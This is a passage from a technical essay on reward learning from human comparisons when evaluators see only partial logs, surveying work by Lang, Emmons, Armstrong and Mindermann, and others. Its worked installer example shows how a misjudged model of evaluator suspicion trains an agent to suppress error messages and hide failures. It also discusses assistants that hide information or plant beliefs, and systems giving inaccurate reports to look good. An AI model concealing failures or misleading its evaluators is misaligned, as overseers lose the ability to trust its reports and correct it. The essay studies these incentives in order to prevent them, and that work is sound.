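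Even if people do choose by regret, errors in the learned advantage function can lead the agent astray when the function is used as a reward. Comparisons of clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to the value of every move. If the constant is too high, the agent can keep collecting reward by going in a circle and never finish the task. If it is too low, the agent may finish when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those, the sign of the total reward along the best circular route predicted which agent would do better.

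Taking the highest-scoring action at each step avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot developers were in effect already doing this, because they trained the model to maximize the score of each reply separately instead of the total score over a conversation. This may help explain why the method worked well despite its doubtful assumption about how people choose.

All of these models require the evaluator and the learner to agree on which state the clip ended in. Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, present the bootstrapped model as a way to address the confusion of value with reward. They treat it as a separate challenge that people may keep track of a situation differently from the agent, so that the learner has to discover what people's rewards refer to. In the installer example, the clip could end with a failure that the log doesn't show. The evaluator's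 expectation would then depend on what they think happened, and a learner that attached it to the true state would make the same mistake as naive learning. Marklund and Van Roy leave hidden events out of their model and suggest combining it with the approach of Lang and colleagues.

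## What happens when the evaluator's information state is misjudged

So far the belief-aware learner has always had the correct belief model. In practice a designer would have to estimate it, and in the installer example a moderate error in the estimate is enough to make the agent hide its failures again.

### What the learner has to know

An evaluator's information state is everything that determines what they believe. For someone reading a log, it consists of what the screen showed, which parts they looked at, what they took those parts to mean, and what they expected of the agent beforehand (their policy prior). The learner can be wrong about any of these.

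The correct row of B depends on what the screen showed. Suppose the interface cuts off long logs and the error message falls in the missing part. The evaluator sees a silent log and values it at −2, but the learner uses the row for the error message and infers that an open failure is worth −2 instead of −4. This is the easiest mistake to prevent, because the program that displays the log can save exactly what it displayed.

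The learner can't tell from a saved copy what the evaluator actually read. Someone who skims may miss the error message half the time, as in the earlier example. To model this evaluator, the learner needs a probability for each of the two rows of B, because the skimmer holds one belief or the other in each comparison and never the average. The skimmer prefers the error log to the silent log 31% of the time, whereas an evaluator with the averaged row would value the error log at −3 and prefer it 27% of the time.

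People also misunderstand what they read. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know that a command can discard error messages. They are certain that a silent log means a skipped installation, so their suspicion is 0 and they value the log at 1. A designer who built B from how the software works might still assume a suspicion of 0.5. Solving 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x = 1 for x, the value of a hidden failure, gives x = 1, so the learner assigns a hidden failure the same value as a skipped installation.

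The policy prior is harder to check than any of these, because nothing on the screen shows it. An evaluator who thinks that skipping, open logging and suppressing errors are equally likely has a suspicion of 1/3 and values the silent log at −1. If the learner assumes the 20/40/40 prior used earlier, it uses a suspicion of 0.5 and infers a value of −3 for a hidden failure. This is higher than the value of an open failure, so the agent suppresses errors. Both priors seem reasonable, so a designer could easily pick the wrong one.

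### Overestimating the evaluator's suspicion

All these mistakes about the silent log come down to a wrong value for one number. Write s for the evaluator's true suspicion and ŝ for the suspicion the learner assumes. As before, hold every other return at its true value, so that skipping CUDA is worth 1 and an open failure −4. The evaluator values the silent log at 1 − 6s, and the learner solves

(1 − ŝ) × 1 + ŝ × x = 1 − 6s, so x = 1 − 6 · (s / ŝ).

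A hidden failure has a true return of −5, which the learner recovers only if ŝ = s. The table shows results for a true suspicion of 0.5, with half of all installations succeeding. Open logging averages 3.5 throughout.

| Suspicion the learner assumes | Inferred return of a hidden failure | Inferred average for suppressing errors | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −11 | 0 | Logs openly |
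| 0.4 | −6.5 | 2.25 | Logs openly |
| 0.5 | −5 | 3.0 | Logs openly |
| 0.6 | −4 | 3.5 | Either |
| 0.75 | −3 | 4.0 | Suppresses errors |
| 0.9 | −2.33 | 4.33 | Suppresses errors |
| 1 | −2 | 4.5 | Suppresses errors |

If the learner assumes that the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability of 0.9 when they read the silent log, it will underestimate how bad hidden failures are. The evaluator valued the log at −2, so the learner infers that a hidden failure is worth −2.33. This is better than the value of an open failure, so the agent hides its errors.

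The reversal occurs once the assumed suspicion exceeds the true suspicion by more than a fifth. For a general penalty r on hiding, the margin is r/5 of the true suspicion, so the more the evaluator dislikes hiding, the more the learner can overestimate suspicion before the reversal occurs.

The margin is proportional to the evaluator's true suspicion, so it is narrowest for trusting evaluators. At a true suspicion of 0.5, the learner can overestimate by 10 percentage points before the agent changes its behaviour. At 0.05, it can overestimate by only 1 point, and it seems unlikely that anyone could estimate a stranger's suspicion that precisely. Above 5/6, no overestimate is large enough to cause the reversal, but naive learning also works there. So whenever the agent needs the correction, a large enough overestimate will make it fail.

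Assuming too little suspicion has the opposite effect. If the learner assumes 0.25, it infers −11 for a hidden failure and penalises hiding far too heavily. This is harmless in the example, where open logging is the best policy anyway, but it does harm when suppressing errors is a side effect of something useful. Suppose the command that discards error messages also installs CUDA more reliably, with a 60% chance of success. That command then averages 4.6 and is the better choice, but the learner calculates an average of 2.2 because it uses −11 for a hidden failure. The agent therefore logs openly and loses 1.1 points on average.

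If concealment is the main worry, assuming too little suspicion is safer than assuming too much. But no assumption helps when the true suspicion is zero, because the learner then infers x = 1 for every positive ŝ.

Naive learning assigns −2 to the hidden failure. Overestimating the evaluator's suspicion always gives a value between −5 and −2, so it is at least as accurate as naive learning, although an assumed suspicion above 0.6 leads to the same behaviour. An assumed suspicion below 1/3 gives a larger error than naive learning does.

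The comparisons would not reveal any of this. For each level of suspicion assumed in the table, the fitted returns reproduce the evaluator's choices exactly, so the training loss is equally low. The designer needs other evidence about the evaluator's belief, or has to learn the belief together with the return, which raises further problems.

### A guarantee for small errors

Lang and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.4) that small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided the true matrix leaves no ambiguity.

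Suppose the learner uses B + Δ instead of B, and let ρ be an upper limit on the size of the error Δ, defined as the greatest length of Δv over all vectors v of length 1. The evaluator's choices still come from the true B, so the learner can infer B·G from them. It then picks the return G̃ that brings (B + Δ)·G̃ as close as possible to B·G.

The bound depends on how strongly B shrinks differences in return. Consider only return functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Let M be the largest and m the smallest factor by which B changes the length of such a function. If there is no ambiguity, m is greater than zero. The theorem, with the polynomial from its appendix written out, then says

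‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · (M / m²) · (12 · M² / m² + 1),

as long as ρ is no larger than M or than √(M² + m²/2) − M. The double bars stand for the length of a vector with one entry per trajectory.

The same expression limits the error in any policy's average return, because an average can't be off by more than the worst single trajectory. The learner can overrate the policy it chooses by at most this amount and underrate the best policy by at most the same amount, so its regret, the gap between the best policy's average return and the chosen policy's, is at most twice that amount.

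How useful this is depends mostly on m. If some change in the return hardly affects what the evaluator expects from any log, m is small and B is nearly singular. To detect such a change, the learner has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies the errors in its belief model. When m is small, halving it makes the bound about sixteen times larger and the permitted error about four times smaller.

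In the earlier example, two noisy actions are worth −1 and 2, a gap of 3. If the evaluator believes what they see with probability q, they judge the gap to be 3 · (2q − 1), so m is 2q − 1. A learner that overestimates q by 5 percentage points infers a gap of 2.67 when the true q is 90%, but only 1.5, half the correct gap, when it is 55%. If the true q is 55% and the learner assumes 45%, it ranks the two actions the wrong way round.

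In the installer calculation, which has only one unknown return, the suspicion s corresponds to m. This also shows why the margin for error is so small when evaluators are trusting.

The bound is also loose. For problems like the noisy one, where B is square and invertible, Lang and colleagues give a simpler version, ρ · 2 · M · ‖G‖ / m², which holds when ρ is at most m/2. With a true q of 2/3 and an assumed q of 0.7, it allows an error of 2.7 points in a policy's average return, and so a regret of 5.4, although the two actions are only 3 points apart. The actual error is 0.25 points for each action, and the learner still picks the right one. The general bound doesn't apply here, because ρ is about 0.067 and the theorem requires it to be below 0.028.

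In realistic problems the bound would be far weaker, because the length ‖G‖ is taken over all trajectories and usually grows with their number. The theorem is best read as showing that the inferred return doesn't jump when the belief model is slightly wrong. A designer can't use it to judge whether a particular belief model is accurate enough.

The theorem covers the NumPy example but not the CUDA example, where the comparisons leave ambiguity. A similar reversal still occurs with NumPy. If the evaluator's true trust that NumPy was installed quietly is t and the learner assumes it is t̂, the learner infers a return of 5 · t/t̂ for a quiet success, relative to stopping after Python. When the assumed trust is more than 25% higher than the true trust, this return falls below 4, the return of a verbose success, and the agent switches to the verbose installation. At a true trust of 0.5, the switch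 requires an error of more than 12.5 percentage points. The theorem's conditions limit its guarantee at this level of trust to errors of slightly under 2 points.

### How a small error can hide an ambiguity

The requirement that there be no ambiguity matters because, if the true belief matrix leaves the return ambiguous, even a tiny error can make the learner certain of a wrong answer.

In the CUDA example, the learner can work out a, the return of stopping at once, separately from h, the return of a hidden failure without the drivers, only if the evaluator's suspicion differs between an empty log and a log that shows only the drivers. Suppose the suspicion is really 0.5 for both logs. The evaluator then values the empty log at −3 and the log with the drivers at −2. After subtracting 1 point for the drivers, the learner gets the same value, −3, from both logs.

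Now suppose the learner believes that the suspicion is 0.49 for the empty log and 0.5 for the other. It has to solve

0.51 · a + 0.49 · h = −3 and 0.50 · a + 0.50 · h = −3.

The only solution is a = h = −3, but the true values are 0 and −6. The learner therefore reaches the naive answer, in which skipping and hiding a failure are equally good. Its reasoning is valid, but it wrongly assumes that the evaluator is more suspicious of one log than the other. If that were true and the evaluator still judged both logs alike, the evaluator would have to be indifferent to whether the agent had hidden a failure.

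Any error that makes the two suspicions unequal gives the same result, whether it is one percentage point or 30. With the correct matrix, the learner could at least have found out that the comparisons didn't settle the question. A designer who sees a unique solution should therefore check whether small changes to the assumed beliefs would alter it.

### Other errors in the model of choice

The evaluator's beliefs are only one part of the model that could be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study such errors in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers what someone wants from their actions instead of from comparisons. The program needs a behavioural model, which describes how wants lead to actions. These models usually assume that people act optimally apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate look for the exact conditions under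 which a given behavioural model tolerates a given kind of error, to determine how much error has to be removed.

If the evaluator follows the Boltzmann rule but the learner assumes twice the correct sensitivity β, the learner infers every difference in return to be half as large as it should be, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An error in B, the model of the evaluator's beliefs, changes the returns of some trajectories relative to others, which can change the ranking. A designer with limited time should therefore probably spend more of it on modeling the beliefs than on estimating β.

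*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even a very mild error in the behavioural model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, and argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of error.

This does not contradict Theorem 5.4, which considers only errors in the beliefs, assumes that the rest of the choice model is correct, and allows a very large constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies wrong models together with what the data leave undetermined. The example of the two suspicions shows why it makes sense to study both problems together.

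### Beliefs that go out of date

Even a belief model that is correct at first may become wrong. Reward learning often alternates between collecting comparisons and training the policy, so the agent's behaviour changes, and evaluators may change their expectations in response.

If the agent changes and the evaluators don't notice, their beliefs become inaccurate, but a belief-aware learner can still use those beliefs if it knows what they are. The learner's correction fails when the evaluators' expectations have changed and the learner still uses the old ones.

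Suppose the evaluators begin with a suspicion of 0.5 and the learner correctly trains the agent to log openly. After reading many honest error messages, the evaluators relax. They now expect the agent to suppress errors only 5% of the time and to skip CUDA 20% of the time. With a 50% failure rate, their suspicion of a silent log falls to

0.025 / (0.20 + 0.025) = 0.11,

and they value such a log at 0.33. A learner that still assumes 0.5 infers a return of −0.33 for a hidden failure. Suppressing errors then appears to average 5.33, against 3.5 for open logging, and the next round of training teaches the agent to hide its failures. The honest behaviour from the first round has created the conditions for concealment in the second. A much smaller change would have been enough, since the reversal occurs as soon as the true suspicion falls below 0.42.

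If the evaluators then discover the hidden failures, their suspicion may rise above 0.5, and the same learner will penalise hiding too heavily. The agent could alternate between the two behaviours. Nobody seems to have tested this, and real evaluators may adjust more slowly. Still, the calculation suggests a designer should update the belief model along with the policy.

Naive learning would benefit if the evaluators kept up perfectly, because an ideal Bayesian who knows the exact policy π judges it correctly on average. In the proof by Lang and colleagues, such a person's beliefs, averaged over the logs that π produces, match what π really does:

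Σ P(o | π) · B(ξ | o, π) = P(ξ | π), summed over all observations o.

The errors on individual logs therefore cancel. They also cancel when the observations are random, and even when the evaluator sees nothing, because the evaluator could work out the policy's average return directly.

But even if the inferred average return for the current policy is correct, training may not improve that policy. The earlier mixture of 20% skipping, 40% open logging and 40% suppression averages 2.8 under both the true returns and the returns that naive learning infers from an evaluator who knows these proportions. Yet the inferred return is higher for suppression (4.5) than for open logging (3.5), so training pushes the agent towards suppression. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to revise their beliefs for every candidate policy, not just the one that produced the logs.

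*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes sufficient conditions for a person to form well-calibrated beliefs. If the assistant's policy is fixed, the person can do so by knowing that policy and how the environment works. If the policy changes between rounds, it is enough to know the initial policy and the rule for updating it. A calibrated prior over policies is also enough. In reward learning, however, the update depends on the feedback, so evaluators would have to predict how their own answers will change the agent, which is hard to imagine paid annotators doing.

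### A case that no evaluator can fix

So far the evaluator has followed the Boltzmann rule. Lang and colleagues show in their Example D.4 that naive learning can't always be made to succeed by having people give feedback in some other way, such as marking down anything ambiguous.

An agent chooses once among three actions. Action a always leads to outcome a, and action b always leads to outcome b. Action c usually leads to outcome c but sometimes leads to outcome a. The evaluator can recognise outcome a but can't tell outcome b from outcome c. Choosing action c is the best policy. For example, if outcomes a, b and c are worth 0, 1 and 10, and action c has a 10% chance of leading to outcome a, choosing it averages 9.

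Whatever rule the evaluator follows, their feedback treats b and c alike, so naive learning assigns both the same value. If this value is higher than a's, the agent chooses b, because b produces the favoured observation every time and c only 90% of the time. If it is lower, the agent chooses a. With the numbers above, the agent earns 1 or 0 instead of 9. It never strictly prefers c, however skilled or well-intentioned the evaluator is.

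The proof concerns naive learning. A belief-aware learner can give b and c different values, but without other evidence, such as a camera that distinguishes b from c, it could just as easily rank b above c as below it.

### When the assistant controls what the person sees

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Their model leaves out a case they mention, in which an AI system manages someone's money and falsely assures them that their assets are growing. When a system can write its own reports, the evaluator's information state depends partly on that system.

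Emmons and colleagues study this problem in assistants that share the person's goals completely, rather than in systems with bad goals. In their games, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, and each may see things the other doesn't. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation.

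Their first example is reassuring because the best assistant reveals its errors. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and can turn logging on first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. The installation succeeds half the time, so without a log the experiment is worth −0.5 on average and the person should not run it. With a log, they run it only after a success and get 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. Unlike the evaluator in the installer example, this person acts on what they read, so hiding a failure lowers the assistant's payoff as much as theirs. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

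This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person can believe the shortened list is complete and will still install a version that works.

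For someone who knows that the assistant leaves out incompatible versions, the shortened list is more informative than the full one, because it shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference by a whole policy. A belief-aware learner has to make the same distinction. One person reading the list may believe that the missing versions don't exist, while another believes that they are incompatible. Their beliefs correspond to different rows of B even though they see the same screen, so the learner can't determine which row to use from a saved copy of the screen.

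An assistant may also interfere in order to learn what the person wants. In another example, someone choosing between two computers on a cluster cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand of processor. If both machines are of the ordinary kind, the choice reveals only the brand preference. The assistant can learn the stronger preference by making one machine look like a graphics machine. It must then interpret the choice based on what the person believed they were choosing, which is belief-aware learning with a belief the assistant planted. The incentive disappears if the person can simply state their preferences, which seems far better than deceiving them.

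The third incentive comes from human error. In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person who reads the summary compares 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, they compare 1 with 0 half the time and often choose wrong, so their average is 3.86. The assistant does slightly better by showing the summary, even though neither side has private information and the person's beliefs are accurate.

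That gain comes with a loss of information about the reward. A learner could recover both 1 and 7 from choices made with the manual, but only their average of 4 from choices made with the summary. The incentive also depends on the assumption that errors follow the Boltzmann rule.

Emmons and colleagues also modelled the trade-off in a simulated game in which a person chooses among several products. Each product's value is the sum of one attribute the person sees and another the assistant may see. Hiding a product steers the person away from it, but also hides the attribute they would have seen. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere. This suggests the problem could grow as assistants come to know more than the people they work for, unless the assistants can explain what they know in a way those people understand.

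## Inferring beliefs and preferences together

The theorems of Lang and colleagues and of Lang and Forré take the evaluator's beliefs as given, but designers rarely know them. It would therefore help if the learner could infer beliefs and values together. This requires assumptions about how people form beliefs, or some other kind of data, because the evaluator's comparisons alone can't determine the beliefs, however many there are.

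### What comparisons leave open

The return affects the evaluator's choices only through B·G, the values the evaluator gives to the logs. In the installer example, if s is the evaluator's suspicion and a hidden failure is d points worse than skipping CUDA, then the silent log looks s·d points worse than an installation the evaluator knows the agent skipped. If skipping is worth 1, as before, the comparisons imply that this gap is 3 points. They therefore determine the product s·d, but not s or d separately.

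An evaluator who believes there is a 10% chance of a failure 30 points worse than skipping makes exactly the same choices as one who believes there is a 75% chance of a failure 4 points worse. But in the first case a hidden failure is worth −29, and the agent should log openly. In the second it is worth −3, which is better than an open failure, so the agent should suppress errors.

The same trade-off exists for whole matrices. Take any invertible matrix M whose rows each sum to 1. Then

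(B·M) · (M⁻¹·G) = B·G,

so the beliefs B·M and the returns M⁻¹·G fit the comparisons as well as the true ones do. The only conditions are that B·M has no negative entries and that some assignment of rewards to states produces M⁻¹·G. For the two explanations of the silent log, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) turns even odds into 90% and 10%, and turns the returns 1 and −5 into 1 and −29.

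If the learner may assume the evaluator holds any beliefs, it can even reverse the evaluator's values. Suppose it replaces G with 6 − G, which makes a hidden failure worth 11 and a success worth −5. The evaluator values a success message at 11, so the learner infers that anyone who reads one is certain the agent has hidden a failure. The other logs all have values between −5 and 11, so the learner can explain each one as a belief in some mixture of the two outcomes, and this absurd account fits every comparison perfectly.

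A designer could rule it out by requiring that evaluators believe only in events that could have produced the log. This requirement is reasonable, but it still leaves s·d = 3.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result about inferring what people want from what they do. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's errors, including false beliefs. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π, so more observation can't help. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

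Every reward function R belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns π. An earlier result then implies that, whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

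- a person who wants nothing and follows π anyway
- a person who always takes the most rewarding next step, and for whom the only rewarding thing is to do what π prescribes
- a person who always takes the least rewarding next step, and for whom doing what π prescribes is the only thing with a negative reward.

A short program can turn any compatible pair into π by applying the planner p to the reward function R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Short programs can also build each absurd pair from π, so none of them is much more complex than π. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true pair gives another compatible pair, in which the person has the opposite values. This reversal takes only a few extra instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

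These arguments make the mild assumption that such steps are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. Even if they are wrong about this, the mirror image is enough to show that simplicity cannot pick out the right account.

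Their poker example comes closest to the problem with beliefs. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular tens, and she calls his bet. She may want money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe he has the tens because he seems confident. Her goals and beliefs are opposite in these two explanations, but both predict that she calls.

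Belief-aware learning avoids the worst of this, because its choice formula fixes every part of the planner except B in advance and rules out people who pursue the opposite of what they want. But a learner that prefers simple explanations would still get the installer example wrong. It would choose the naive return G_obs, which fits the comparisons at any level of suspicion and needs no belief model, and the agent would then hide its errors.

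### Assuming that people reason the same way across tasks

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about people's values or reasoning that observation can't supply. These can be much weaker than full rationality. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This is not enough on its own, because someone who consistently pursues the opposite of their values also satisfies it. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some tasks.

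In the installer example, consistency would go a long way if the evaluator were Bayesian. Suppose the evaluator expects the agent to suppress errors k times as often as it skips CUDA, and knows that a fraction f of installations fail on a given machine. Their suspicion after a silent log is then k·f / (1 + k·f), so the log looks worse than a skip by

d · k·f / (1 + k·f) points.

On a machine where half the installations fail, this gap is 3 points. If the gap is 1 point on another machine, where only 10% fail, the two equations have a single, correct solution, k = 2 and d = 6. The learner has separated beliefs from values without being told either, but only by assuming that evaluators know the failure rates, apply Bayes' rule and expect the same behaviour from the agent on every machine. A third machine would test these assumptions, because if they hold, the gap at a failure rate of 25% should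 be exactly 2 points.

To avoid such detailed assumptions, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner. They tested it on simulated people who moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some of these people discounted the future inconsistently or looked only a few steps ahead. The most relevant here had false beliefs about the results of their own moves. Overconfident people overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and underconfident people underestimated it.

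One method trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second method used no known rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner and rewards learned together | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
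|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Overconfident, noisy choices | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, noisy choices | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But joint learning earned only 2.6% of the maximum without the near-optimal starting point, so its success depended heavily on the assumption about rationality. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network's inaccuracy often hurt performance more than learning the bias helped.

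The gain is smallest for false beliefs. When choices were free of noise, an exact planner that ignored the false beliefs earned at least 97.5%, more than any network that tried to learn them. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well in such grids because the person eventually reaches the best square and so reveals where it is. An evaluator reading a log that omits the outcome never learns what it was, so the grids probably understate how much a false belief matters for ratings. The results date from 2019 and better networks might change them, but they support Shah and colleagues' recommendation to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

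### Reading beliefs and desires from actions

Cognitive scientists have studied the same problem in how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

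The decision to look behind the building has the same ambiguity as a silent log. If he expects the Mexican truck with probability p, and prefers it to the Korean one by m points, the detour is worthwhile when

p · m > cost of the detour.

Someone who gives up 4 points for a chance at a better lunch expects to break even if they think they have a 10% chance of a lunch 40 points better, or a 50% chance of one 8 points better. Their choice alone therefore doesn't show both what they believe and how much they want the better lunch. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum acknowledge this general difficulty using the example of a man who walks to a closed library. He may think it is open, or he may be almost sure it's closed but need a book desperately.

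The inference is easier because the student acts again after learning more. When he returns to the Korean truck, he has seen what both spots contain, so this choice shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese food, whatever he believed before. A desire for Lebanese food therefore can't explain the detour, which leaves a desire for Mexican food. The observer also knows what the student could see at each step, because a building blocks the view in a predictable way.

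The model describes the student as a planner with incomplete information. He updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule as new places come into view, pays 1 point for each action, and chooses actions by a Boltzmann rule. The observer runs this description backwards:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires).

The first factor includes how the student's beliefs change with what he sees. The second is the observer's prior, which is roughly uniform over a grid of possible beliefs and desires.

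Sixteen people watched animations of such walks and used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially expected to find. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported results for 73 scenarios, compared with 54 in the 2011 study. Both studies describe 78 animations and 16 participants, so they may share data. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

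| Model of the student | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Walks at no cost | not tested | not tested | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No mental states, only cues from movement | not tested | not tested | 0.62 | 0.77 |

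One model assumes that the student knows where every truck is, just as naive reward learning assumes that evaluators know everything relevant. It predicted even desires less accurately than the full model did. The cue-based model matched the full model on beliefs, but it needed ten fitted weights and was the least accurate on desires in the 2017 study.

In another experiment, the observers knew what the student preferred and had to infer the carts' locations from his path. Over 114 judgments, the full model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91, and none of the other models exceeded 0.63. Someone who knows what a person values can therefore use that person's choices to learn about the world as well as about the person's beliefs.

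All these correlations measure agreement with other people's guesses. The students were animations with no true desires, so the experiments can't show that the inferences are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect this agreement, since they think people can interpret one another only because they share assumptions. But the agreement does suggest that the assumptions are explicit enough to program, which is encouraging for building them into a learner.

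Other researchers have applied joint inference to particular errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that uses Bayesian inference to identify short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting together with the person's preferences. Shah and colleagues point to a method by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine for cases where people misunderstand how their actions affect the world. In each method, researchers specify the possible error in advance, and Shah and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong error can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

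A false belief can make someone's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, a 2021 paper, gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their path reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one. An observer must know about the optimism to interpret the path correctly.

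### From actions to ratings

A rating contains less information about a person's beliefs and preferences than a walk does. The evaluator reads a log and chooses, but doesn't find out what happened, so there is no later, better-informed choice to compare with the first.

A Bayesian learner can still produce an answer from ratings, but the answer depends heavily on its prior. Suppose the learner considers all values of suspicion s from 0 to 1 equally likely, and likewise all values of d from 0 to some maximum. From unlimited comparisons, it learns that s·d = 3. If the maximum is 20 points, its average estimate for a hidden failure is −8.0 and the agent logs openly, but if the maximum is 6 points, the estimate is −3.3 and the agent suppresses errors. Both priors allow the true value of d, which is 6, and further comparisons would not make the two estimates agree.

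Evaluators could provide more information if they had something like the student's option to look behind the building. Suppose they can pay to see the full terminal session before choosing between the silent log and a sure outcome worth −2. Without looking, they are indifferent. If they look, they gain 3 points whenever the agent merely skipped CUDA, and nothing when it hid a failure, because they then take the sure outcome. Looking is therefore worth

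3 · (1 − s) points.

This is worth 2.7 points to someone with a suspicion of 0.1 but only 0.75 points to someone with a suspicion of 0.75, although both rate the silent log at −2. We can infer s from how many points each person would give up for it, then use s·d = 3 to find d. But the evaluators would need a real stake in the outcome, which paid annotators usually don't have.

Another option is to estimate beliefs from data that contain no preferences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* does this for the learner's own beliefs about hidden states. The method first fits a model of the environment to sequences of observations and actions by alternating between estimating the hidden states and improving the model. It then infers rewards from comparisons. The hidden state could in principle include what a user believes, and the paper mentions users'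 beliefs and goals as things a system can't observe.

But its guarantee requires the influence of past hidden states to fade fairly quickly. For any two hidden states, the same action must lead to next-state probabilities that overlap. If the observations from any two states overlap by half, the next-state probabilities must overlap by more than 60%. If a failed installation stays failed and a skipped one stays skipped, their next-state probabilities barely overlap, so the guarantee would not cover them.

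### Asking evaluators what they think happened

The most direct way to learn s is to ask evaluators. After comparing two logs, an evaluator could estimate how likely it is that the silent one omits a failure.

Averaging makes random error in the answers manageable. If individual reports scatter around the true suspicion with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averaging 16 of them reduces the standard error to 5 points. When the true suspicion is 0.5, the agent still logs openly if the estimate is off by up to 10 points, so the standard error is half the margin. Trusting evaluators are harder to measure precisely enough because the margin is smaller. At a true suspicion of 0.05, it is 1 point, and even if reports scatter by only 5 points, reducing the standard error to half the margin would take about 100 answers.

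Systematic error is worse because averaging doesn't remove it. The main risk is that the question makes people more suspicious. Suppose it raises their suspicion from 0.5 to 0.65, and the learner uses the higher figure to interpret choices they made before hearing the question. The learner then infers a value of −3.6 for a hidden failure, and the agent hides its errors. If people play down their suspicion out of politeness, the error is in the safer direction.

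Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what it did. Accurate answers would remove the evaluator's uncertainty, so nobody would need to model that uncertainty. But the answers have to reflect what the system actually represents, in concepts the evaluator understands, which they describe as an unsolved problem. A system trained to look good would also have an incentive to give inaccurate answers.

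### Showing evaluators the outcome

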